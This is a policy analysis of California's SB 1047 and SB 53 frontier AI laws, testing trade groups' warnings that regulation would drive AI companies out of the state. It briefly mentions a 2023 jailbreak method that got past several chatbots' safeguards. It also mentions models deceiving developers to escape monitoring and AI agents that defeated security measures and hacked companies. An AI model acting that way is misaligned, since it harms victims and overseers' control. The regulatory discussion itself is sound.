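# The warning that California's SB 53 would drive AI companies out of the state

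## The 2024 fight over SB 1047 and the first warnings that companies would leave

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. Trade associations warned that it would drive innovation out of California. Some of them had issued a similar warning a year earlier about SB 1047, a stricter bill that the legislature passed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

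Legislators in Sacramento take the warning seriously because AI companies and their well-paid staff pay a lot of tax. When the California Legislative Analyst's Office, the state's fiscal adviser, reviewed a separate AI ballot proposal, it noted that the measure could affect state and local revenue by changing how AI companies operate in California. The state could also lose its lead in AI. Newsom (2024) wrote in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A legislator who believes that regulation will drive these companies to Texas has to weigh that loss against any safety the regulation provides.

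### What SB 1047 would have required

A frontier model is one of the largest and most capable general-purpose AI systems, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude. SB 53 and SB 1047 both set a more precise threshold based on the computation used in training, which must exceed 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). SB 1047, the 2024 bill, covered a model only if that computing power also cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also applied to models made by training a covered model further ("fine-tuning") with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million.

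Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat in the state senate, wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. In 2024 he was concerned with what SB 1047 called "critical harm." The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes a model commits with little human oversight, as well as other, similarly serious harms.

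The California Legislature passed the final version of *Senate Bill No. 1047* on August 29, 2024. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, make sure it could be fully shut down, and write a safety and security protocol, with a redacted copy for the public. A full shutdown meant stopping training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies outsiders had already downloaded. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. From January 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have signed an annual statement of compliance for the Attorney General, and the developer would have had to report safety incidents to the same office within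 72 hours. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations on audits and on which models the law covered.

The Attorney General could seek a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation that caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30% for any later violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million. Brice (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*, reported penalties of $50,000 and $100,000, which in the final text applied only to auditors and operators of large computing clusters. The Attorney General could also sue for court orders and damages, including punitive damages, so a developer could owe more than these percentages.

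People disagreed about whether this was a heavy burden. In its 2024 analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the requirements "not onerous", partly because they applied only to models above the $100 million threshold.

### What opponents predicted, and on what grounds

Chamber of Progress, which describes itself as a center-left tech industry coalition, made the bluntest prediction that companies would leave. On a campaign page titled *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, it wrote that the bill was "encouraging tech companies to flee the state", taking their tax revenue with them. The group objected to the bill's cost and vagueness, but most sharply to the risk of prison. Developers would have had to certify, under penalty of perjury, that a model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. Perjury in California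 carries up to four years in prison, and the group called the threat a "surefire way to force developers to flee California".

Wiener amended the bill in mid-August, and the version that reached Newsom contains no perjury clause. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) lists the removal of criminal penalties for perjury among the main changes, leaving civil penalties for false statements to the authorities. The amendments also dropped the Frontier Model Division, the proposed agency that was to receive the certifications. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* notes that they kept the Board of Frontier Models.

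The fear of perjury convictions was exaggerated even before the bill was amended. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* explains that a perjury conviction in California requires that a person willfully stated something as true while knowing it to be false. A developer who honestly misjudged a model would not have met that test. Chamber of Progress reasonably objected that the draft asked developers to vouch for a model before testing had shown what it could do, but that was only a reason to rewrite the clause, which Wiener did.

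By August 28 the group was making a different argument. *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) quotes a passage from its joint letter with NetChoice, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and others, in which they objected to "burdensome compliance costs" and uncertainty over which models the bill covered. The release also includes a disclaimer that Chamber of Progress does not speak for individual partner companies and that they have no vote on its positions, which is relevant when reading any trade group's forecast.

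The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) and the Consumer Technology Association wrote jointly to Newsom on August 30, the day after the final vote. They warned that signing the bill would "inevitably lead innovators to consider doing business elsewhere", which stops short of predicting that companies would leave. They conceded that even this might not happen, but said uncertain liability would still hurt American companies against foreign rivals. The two associations named no company with plans to move and gave no figures. They argued that because nobody yet had reliable standards for measuring how a model might be misused, developers would have to "attempt the impossible" and foresee every misuse.

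They were right that the measurement of AI risk was immature, but they overstated the duty. The final bill required "reasonable care" against unreasonable risks, which is much less than foreseeing everything, and it listed factors for a court to weigh, such as how a developer's protocol compared with those of its competitors. Still, a court would apply that standard after the harm had happened, so a cautious lawyer could have found plenty to worry about.

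The only prediction from a frontier developer came in an August 21 letter to Wiener from OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. He wrote that SB 1047 would slow innovation and lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state" (OpenAI, 2024), but he did not say that OpenAI would leave. On companies, he quoted an August 7 letter from Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, who saw a real risk that they would "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

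An engineer who takes a job in Seattle has left California. But a company that reincorporates in another state may keep its offices and staff where they are, and a company can withhold a model from Californians while staying in San Francisco. Press coverage did not distinguish between these events, and within days Brice was reporting that OpenAI had claimed companies would leave.

Kwon offered no evidence for the forecast. He spent most of the letter arguing that rules for frontier models should be left to the federal government, because the risks concern national security and a patchwork of state laws would slow the industry down. That argument, even if correct, is not evidence about whether any company would have moved.

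AI companies were also divided over the bill. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Anthropic, one of the San Francisco companies that SB 1047 was written for, had criticized an earlier version. After the amendments, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the harms, though Brice reports that the company still worried about overly broad enforcement.

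### The Encina study

The consulting firm Encina Advisors tried to give the prediction an economic basis in *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024). The six-slide study concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries "will cease operations or will move out of state". It is dated August 12, a few days before the amendments.

Encina did not name a client. The California Foundation for Commerce and Education, a research body affiliated with the California Chamber of Commerce, lists the study among its reports. The Chamber led the business coalition against the bill and publicized the findings in *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes*, without naming a funder. A fair guess is that the Chamber's side paid for the study, but neither organization said so when presenting it. Sponsorship would not make the analysis wrong, and the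 study's method is a larger problem than its funding.

Encina began with California's lead in AI. It cited the *Forbes* list on which 32 of the 50 most promising privately held AI companies were Californian (apparently the source of Newsom's figure, though "promising" and "privately held" had been dropped by the time of the veto). It also reported that AI startups in the San Francisco Bay Area raised $27.4 billion in 2023, or 52.6% of the world total. It then turned to doubts about liability and the tax revenue at stake. These figures described what California could lose if companies left, but Encina assumed that they would leave and did not estimate how many. Its slides contain no survey of developers, no figure for the cost of complying or relocating, and no review of what companies did after earlier California laws. Encina acknowledged that the potential loss was difficult to quantify.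 Its only argument about relocation was that other states "could be attractive" because they already had clusters of AI companies and moving there would cost less than moving overseas.

The case for the assumption was weak. Encina argued that startups could not be sure of escaping the bill, relying on a question-and-answer piece from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that was campaigning against the bill. The firm asked, for example, whether researchers' salaries and the price of data would count toward the $100 million. Under the final text, only the cost of computing power counted. Encina also warned that more startups would cross the computing threshold as computers improved. But a model also had to pass the cost threshold, which state regulators had no power to lower. A startup that spent more than $10 million fine-tuning somebody else's frontier model had more reason for concern.

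Encina's stronger evidence was technical. Researchers had shown in 2023 that a single method of attack could get past the safeguards of several leading chatbots, and Encina inferred that developers might be unable to affirm that their models posed no unreasonable risk. That is a real difficulty for anyone who has to sign a compliance statement, but Encina did not address how many signatories would move rather than sign.

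Encina used a federal category covering research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences to represent the AI industry, because companies like OpenAI and Anthropic fall within it. The category also includes many laboratories that have nothing to do with AI. In 2023 it had 3,496 establishments in California, with 111,259 employees and $24.0 billion in wages, and Encina estimated the employees' state income tax at about $1.86 billion. California would lose that sum only if all of those employees left or stopped working, but SB 1047 applied only to developers spending over $100 million on the computing for one model, or $10 million on fine-tuning one. Encina also reported that the state's capital gains tax had risen from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion in ten years and called this "a 32% increase", when it is an increase of about 132%. The Chamber repeated the error in its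 announcement.

Encina gave no job-loss figure for SB 1047, though it had estimated losses for several earlier bills that the Chamber had labeled "job killers". Those estimates ranged from about 2,100 jobs for a pay-data bill to between 340,600 and 1.02 million for a 32-hour work week, according to CalChamber Alert's *Economic Impact Study Estimates Job Losses*.

### Wiener's reply and the veto

Wiener answered OpenAI the same day, in a press release that Longterm Wiki preserves as *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*. He said the claim that companies would leave was a "tired argument" that the industry had also made against California's data privacy law, "with that fear never materializing", though he cited no figures. He mainly argued that the bill covered companies doing business in California wherever they had their headquarters, so "locating outside of California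 does not avoid compliance with the bill".

If Wiener was right about the bill's reach, a company that moved its offices but kept selling to Californians would still have been subject to SB 1047. That answers the simplest form of the warning, but not Lofgren's other possibility, that a developer might keep a model out of the California market altogether. Nor does it fully answer Kwon's point that engineers and founders might follow opportunity elsewhere, whatever the law's reach. Wiener also said that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision. This was nearly true, since Kwon had objected to state agencies overseeing safety protocols for national security risks but hardly at all to what the protocols would contain.

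Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His main objection was that SB 1047 classified models by size and cost rather than by the danger they posed, and he did not base the decision on companies leaving. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large one. His worry about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement" was the closest the veto message came to the trade groups' case. He disagreed with OpenAI's central argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, provided it was based on evidence.

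Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. The veto also meant that the prediction was never tested, since no developer had to choose between hiring an SB 1047 auditor and leaving the state. Newsom then convened a group of experts on frontier models, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener wrote SB 53 to put the group's recommendations into law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the new bill as "much narrower than its predecessor", but it drew the same warning that companies would leave.

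## What opponents said SB 53 would do

SB 53 met little resistance at first, probably because its early requirements were modest. The version of March 27, 2025, protected whistleblowers at the largest AI developers and set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) heard the bill on April 8 and recorded no timely opposition. The full Senate later passed it 37–0.

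Opponents appeared in July, when Wiener expanded SB 53 into a transparency bill, a change he announced on July 9 in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) took up the expanded bill on July 16, Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and several technology trade groups opposed it unless Wiener amended it. Wiener and the committee agreed on further amendments, including a requirement for outside audits, but he dropped that requirement in early September.

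Two of the opponents criticized a cost threshold that Wiener had already removed, so any warning about SB 53 has to be matched to the version of the bill it described.

| Version of SB 53 (2025) | Developers covered | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|
| March 27 | Those that trained a model with computing power costing at least $100 million | None |
| July 8 | Those that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | None |
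| Amendments agreed for the July 16 hearing | The same, if they also had over $100 million in annual revenue | Every year from 2030 |
| September 5 | All above 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for those with over $500 million in revenue | None |

### The audits and the Consumer Technology Association

Under the July amendments, a large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year starting January 1, 2030. The auditor would have checked whether the company had substantially complied with its published safety protocol, and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear to check. The company would have kept the full report for five years, and the Attorney General would have received a high-level summary. The committee argued that the public should not expect developers to assess themselves honestly without independent oversight, and compared self-assessment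 to letting students grade their own exams. It accepted that the AI auditing industry was young, and chose 2030 to give the industry time to grow.

On August 12, the Consumer Technology Association (2025), which represents more than 1,200 companies and runs the CES trade show, wrote to ask Newsom to veto five AI bills, including SB 53, if they reached him in their current form. It wrote that the new audit requirement showed that SB 53 had "moved in the wrong direction" and would create an "unworkable compliance regime that would drive innovation out of California".

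This is the best-known version of the warning about SB 53, but it is vague. "Innovation" could leave California if a company moved its headquarters or opened its next laboratory in another state, or if a founder started a company elsewhere. The association did not say which it expected. It named no company, gave no figures, and did not explain why a developer would rather relocate than hire an auditor. It also did not mention that the first audit was more than four years away.

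Its doubts about the feasibility, scope and privacy of the audits were more reasonable. The Business Software Alliance (2025), which lobbies for makers of business software and whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, made the same case in more detail on August 21. It pointed out that companies had few established ways to choose a competent auditor, that auditors had no agreed standards to apply, and that the bill did not protect trade secrets in the summary sent to the Attorney General. These are good reasons to expect expensive audits of uncertain value, but much weaker evidence about where a company would put its offices.

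The Consumer Technology Association also had some leverage because it publishes a scorecard that ranks states by how well they treat technology startups. It told Newsom that signing any one of the five bills would likely lower California's ranking.

The association also objected to "measuring compute capability by cost", which SB 53 no longer did. In July, Wiener had replaced the cost threshold with one based on the number of computing operations, and the only $100 million threshold left in the bill applied to a developer's revenue. The complaint fits the March version of the bill, although the association had evidently read the July amendments, since it knew about the audits.

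Wiener removed the audits in the amendments of September 5. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed their removal among several changes made to address opponents' concerns, and Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the tech industry had weakened the bill. The association had tied its prediction that innovation would leave specifically to the audits, so the amendments removed the reason it had given. Its remaining arguments were a preference for federal rules, a fear that transparency reports would help competitors, and a complaint that the definition of catastrophic risk was too broad. It had also claimed that all five bills together would put California's leadership in AI in jeopardy.

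The association was still listed as an opponent when the committee reviewed the bill on September 11. But the committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, because the amendments had gone into print only late the week before, so the listing is weak evidence that the association still expected innovation to leave. Its August forecast was about a requirement that the law now in force does not contain, so it was not a forecast about that law.

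### Chamber of Progress

Chamber of Progress made its prediction before Wiener added the audits, so removing them did not address the group's concerns. In a letter that the committee reprinted in July, the group argued that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague and included abstract dangers, such as a model escaping human control. Companies, it argued, might then be liable for what a model could do rather than what it had done. It wrote that this uncertainty "could push critical AI development efforts out of state or abroad", and that the required transparency reports "may discourage responsible companies from operating in California".

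No other trade group predicted so directly that SB 53 would make companies leave, but the group was more cautious than it had been about SB 1047. In 2024 it called that bill's perjury clause a sure way to make developers flee. It wrote only that they "could" or "may" leave over SB 53.

The group had a point about vagueness. The July text counted the ability to "assist in a cyberattack" as a dangerous capability, and much ordinary software could do that. But the group overstated the legal danger. The bill required a developer to publish its safety protocol and test results, report serious incidents, and avoid misleading the public about risk. It did not make a developer liable merely because someone thought its model might be dangerous.

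Parts of the letter were also out of date. The group attacked an "arbitrary $100,000,000 compute cost threshold to determine eligibility for protections". The March version of the bill had used such a threshold to decide which companies' employees received whistleblower protection, but it was gone from the July 8 text. The group discussed the July amendments elsewhere in the letter, so it had probably revised an earlier draft and missed this passage.

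The letter also warned that the bill would place a heavy administrative burden on startups. The bill, however, applied only to developers that had used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, which, according to its findings, meant companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars. A few startups raise that much money, but the bill would not have applied to most startups.

By September the group had a different complaint. Albergotti (2025), in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, quoted a policy analyst writing for Chamber of Progress, who argued that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". This description is largely right. A developer that fails to publish its safety framework breaks the law even if nobody gets hurt, which is how disclosure laws usually work. The complaint is also nearly the opposite of the industry's 2024 complaint about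 unforeseeable harms. A law that penalizes missing documents is easier to comply with, since a company knows whether it has published them.

### Opponents who did not predict an exodus

CalChamber, which had publicized the Encina study in 2024, took a milder position on SB 53. In September it wrote jointly with two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, to thank Wiener for "meaningful improvements" and ask for more. The passages that the committee reprinted contain no prediction that companies would leave.

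They objected first that the bill singled out large companies. They argued that small ones could build dangerous models too, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as their example. Chamber of Progress raised nearly the opposite concern in its letter, where it feared that SB 53 would burden startups.

The groups also worried that hackers or foreign governments might try to steal the summaries that large developers would regularly have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services about the risks from models they used internally. They called a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" excessive and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. The $1 million was the maximum, and the fine would depend on how serious the violation was. But they were right to complain about correcting mistakes, because the July amendments had given companies 30 days to fix a first minor violation and had capped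 the penalty for such violations at $10,000, and the September text dropped both provisions.

The Business Software Alliance came closer to the warning. It feared that SB 53 would stifle frontier models in California "even as those models continue to be developed elsewhere". It may have meant that Californian companies would move their work elsewhere, or only that they would fall behind competitors outside the state. The alliance did not elaborate, and spent the rest of its letter on drafting problems. One was that the bill would have required a report to the state if a clerical error briefly gave an employee access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), even if the employee changed nothing.

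OpenAI did not mention SB 53 by name, but its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom on August 11 asking that California not duplicate rules that companies already followed. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, proposed that the state treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code, and Lehane said the code's requirements were similar to many that California was considering, so it is hard to argue that such requirements would have driven OpenAI out.

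Lehane mentioned only small companies leaving. He urged California to spare startups "a liability regime that pushes them out of California" and to exempt them from rules that larger companies could more easily bear. SB 53 already had a revenue threshold by then, which largely met this request. The September text also met part of his main request by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with federal rules at least as strict as California's. After the signing, OpenAI said it was pleased that the state had created a path toward harmonization with the federal government (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*).

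Lima-Strong also reports that Meta called the law "a positive step", while the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress, whose members include some of the big developers, asked Newsom to veto it. According to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group's chief executive, Ahmad Thomas, promised to keep working against "undue burdens" on innovative companies but did not predict that any would leave. Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz said the law risked "squeezing out startups, slowing innovation, and entrenching the biggest players". He was talking about startups losing out to large companies, which can happen without any company leaving the state.

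### The argument from precedent

There is a stronger case against SB 53 than any of these groups made in full. Even if complying with the law costs little, a founder choosing where to build a company has to think about the rules California will have in ten years. Once the state has defined a frontier developer and set up an office to receive incident reports, a legislator who wants stricter rules only has to amend an existing law. From 2027, the California Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to change the definitions of who is covered. Other states may pass their own laws, with different deadlines and penalties. A founder who expects all this might start the company in another state, and it would not be counted among the companies that left California.

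Parts of this argument appeared throughout 2025. Albergotti reported that AI companies saw SB 53 as the first step down a slippery slope, and asked how far legislators could go "before the state's biggest source of tax revenue begins to flee". Lehane warned against creating an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, a 1970 law meant to stop construction from harming the environment. Albergotti wrote that the law tied up the state in long legal battles. In *"Little Tech" Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law* (2025), the American Innovators Network feared "a patchwork of 50-state compliance regimes" that would hurt startups.

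The history of SB 53 lends this some support. When the committee argued for audits in July 2025, it cited the RAISE Act, a similar bill that New York's legislature had just passed and that the committee said required them. New York's bill thus helped make California's stricter, though only for seven weeks. The two bills also differed in ways that mattered for compliance. New York's gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while SB 53 gave them 15 days. New York's also set penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

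Audits returned to California legislation within a year. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that Newsom had signed new bills on independent audits by mid-September 2026. Moses (2026) describes two audit laws in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. One creates a voluntary scheme for state-approved auditors and the other a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029, but neither requires developers to be audited. An executive order of September 18 went further, directing state agencies to draw up recommendations by November 16 on mandatory independent verification, auditors stationed inside companies, emergency shutdown of models and wider incident reporting.

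The opponents who expected California to consider heavier rules were right, but it is less clear that SB 53 was the cause. The legislature had already voted for compulsory audits and a shutdown requirement in SB 1047, a year before SB 53 became law, and New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act while SB 53 was still a bill. Californian politicians would probably have returned to these ideas anyway, especially as AI systems grew more capable. The comparison with the environmental law is also weak. That law became notorious for litigation, but the July text of SB 53 let only the Attorney General sue for its civil penalties.

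Conflicting state rules are also a weak reason to leave California. If many states regulate frontier models, a company that sells across the country has to deal with all of them, and leaving California would not free it from the other states' rules. A federal law would address the conflict, and the American Innovators Network asked for one. The remaining argument is that founders will start companies elsewhere because they fear what California might do next. Such founders may exist, but none of these groups named one in 2025.

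## What SB 53 requires and what it costs a company

A company's duties under SB 53 depend on the computing power it used to train its largest model and its revenue in the previous calendar year. A company that has never begun training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations has no duties under the law, however much money it makes. A company above that threshold is a frontier developer and has a few duties. If its revenue also exceeds $500 million, it is a large frontier developer and has many more.

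*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) counts affiliates' revenue toward the $500 million threshold, so a small laboratory controlled by a large company has the full set of duties. A well-funded startup with few customers does not, even if it spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer with revenue up to $500 million | Large frontier developer |
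|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | Basic facts only | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers on its safety staff | Yes | Yes, and provide an anonymous internal channel |
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
| Send the state confidential summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes, normally every three months |
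| Maximum civil penalty | None in SB 53 | $1 million per violation |

### The duties of every frontier developer

The basic transparency report is short. It lists the company's website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A developer can include all this in a model card, the technical summary that AI companies often release with a model. Most companies would publish nearly all of it anyway, if only to attract customers.

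Few events trigger the duty to report critical safety incidents. These incidents include death or injury caused by stolen or altered model weights or by loss of control over a model, and any harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially raises catastrophic risk. The developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

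Whistleblower protection carries more legal risk for a small frontier developer. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the authorities or their managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. If an employee shows that such a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees.

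SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, according to the enacted text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier developer with too little revenue to count as large still breaks the law if it skips its transparency report, but SB 53 sets no fine for it.

Most startups never reach this tier. A company that builds a medical chatbot on OpenAI's models hasn't trained a model itself, so it has no duties under SB 53. A startup that downloads a free frontier model and trains it a little further is a harder case, because the threshold of 10^26 operations counts the computing power used in the original training run. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, that much computing power. The startup has not, so it appears to be exempt, though it might not have been under SB 1047.

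### What large developers have to add

A large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it uses outside evaluators. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the reasons for the change.

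With each new frontier model, the company also publishes a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role outside evaluators played. It regularly sends the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. The company must give its safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and must send anyone who makes a report monthly updates on the investigation.

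The Consumer Technology Association feared that transparency reports would help competitors. The law partly addresses this concern by letting developers redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security, if they describe what they redacted and why and keep the full information for five years. The summaries of internal risks are also exempt from California's public records law. Each time a company releases a model, its lawyers still have to help decide what it can justify withholding.

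### What the law leaves to the company

SB 53 does not require models to meet a safety standard, developers to get a license before training or releasing them, or auditors to check developers' work. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called this a "very light-touch approach" in its September analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which says developers have to disclose "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. For example, a company's framework must describe its approach to outside evaluators, but on the committee's reading the company could apparently write that it uses none.

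A large developer decides how much most of its compliance will cost. The expensive parts of AI safety are testing models thoroughly, guarding their weights and delaying a release when the tests go badly, and the company says in its own framework how much of this it will do. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if the company then fails to follow that framework. Because breaking a safety promise now risks a fine and not just embarrassment, the company's lawyers have a reason to make its promises vaguer.

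A Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), *Trust but Verify*, describes the law as a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while the government checks their claims. The checking is the less developed half. The report recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that it hears enough about serious incidents. (One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.)

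### How much compliance might cost

Neither the Encina study nor the Consumer Technology Association estimated the cost of compliance. If a company with just over $500 million in revenue that has trained one frontier model hired ten people to write the framework, prepare the reports and run the internal channel, at a full cost of $500,000 each, it would spend $5 million a year, or about 1% of its revenue. Ten people is a guess, and probably a high one for a company that already tests its models and publishes the results. Even $5 million is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, and a company seems unlikely to relocate its staff to save that much.

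The fines are smaller still, at most $1 million per violation, or about 0.2% of this company's revenue. If the company failed to publish a framework, missed an incident report and misled the public about a risk, it could owe $3 million, or 0.6%. The total could be higher, because the law does not say what counts as a single violation. A court might have to decide whether a framework that is a month late is one violation or many.

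For a model at SB 1047's cost threshold, the bill's maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million would have been 2% and 6% of the same company's revenue. But those fines applied only if there was harm or an imminent threat, while a large developer can be fined under SB 53 for a missing document.

Wiener also lowered the penalties in SB 53 itself. The July version capped the penalty for one violation at $10 million and set the revenue threshold for the main duties at $100 million, so a company at the threshold could have lost up to 10% of a year's revenue for one violation. The September amendments lowered the cap and raised the threshold, which reduced that figure to 0.2%.

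Other amendments made the law less intrusive or easier to predict, according to the committee:

- Several kinds of critical safety incident now have to cause actual harm before a developer must report them. This disposes of the Business Software Alliance's example of a clerical error that briefly exposes a model's weights.
- A false statement about risk does not break the law if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.
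- The Attorney General lost the power to change by regulation which developers the law covers.
- Cities and counties may not pass their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

The change to the Attorney General's powers slightly weakens the argument from precedent, because a state official cannot bring more companies under SB 53 without a vote in the legislature.

### Anthropic's support as evidence

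On September 8, 2025, three days after these amendments, Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill. It was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Anthropic wrote that it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

Anthropic, which would have to obey SB 53, knew more about the law's cost than a trade association did, and evidently found it acceptable. The legislature's findings suggest why. They state that the major AI developers had already adopted frontier AI frameworks voluntarily and that publishing them was an industry best practice. For a developer with a good framework, SB 53 mostly made an existing document compulsory. On December 19, 2025, nearly two weeks before the law took effect, Anthropic outlined how it would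 comply. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that no other major AI company had yet done so.

But Anthropic also stood to gain from the law, since a company that already pays for safety testing and reporting benefits when its rivals have to pay for some of it too. Anthropic might therefore have supported SB 53 even if it had expected the law to cost other developers a lot. The legislature also found that some developers were not reporting consistently or in enough detail, and those developers had more work to do to comply.

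Meta and OpenAI, which had both opposed SB 1047, also reacted warmly after Newsom signed SB 53. Their reaction would be surprising if the law were so burdensome that they had to leave the state. It is only modest evidence, though, because a company may be polite about a law it dislikes after it passes.

### The complaint that the law is too weak

Other critics thought SB 53 required too little. Winshell had reported that tech lobbying weakened the bill, and the amendments support that claim. Some fixed defects, but others are harder to defend. Wiener removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, although a contractor who tests models may see the same dangers as an employee. He also removed the risk assessments for internally used models from the public disclosures, so the public may learn little about those models.

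The penalties are another weak point, especially for the largest companies. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a developer with $50 billion in revenue. In the example above, a year of compliance cost five times the maximum fine, so a cynical company could save money by ignoring the law. But it would also invite a public lawsuit and repeated fines, which may deter it more than the first $1 million.

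SB 53 does not protect developers from claims under other laws. In November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). A developer whose model causes serious damage may therefore owe far more than SB 53's maximum fine.

The narrow definition of a critical safety incident soon looked like a mistake. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on September 18, described AI agents that had defeated their developers' security measures and hacked other companies, in some cases for months before anyone noticed. Newsom asked officials to consider a wider definition that would include such incidents, which suggests he doubted whether SB 53 already required developers to report them. A model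 that hacks another company may injure nobody and do far less than $1 billion in damage.

Some supporters of limited regulation don't think the law went too far. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and colleagues likewise treat SB 53 as a first step that California will have to build on.

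The specific complaints about SB 53 are that its fines are low, it requires companies to report few incidents, and it doesn't require outside checks. All of these make the law cheaper to obey, though they don't refute the warning that companies would leave, because a weak law can still be expensive.

### How the burden could grow

The two auditing laws that Newsom signed in September 2026 add little to the cost of SB 53. SB 813, which created the voluntary scheme for state-approved auditors ("independent verification organizations"), takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to a press release from the office of its author, state Senator Jerry McNerney. AB 1405, which created the register, regulates the auditors, so it would affect developers mainly through the price and quality of the audits they choose to buy.

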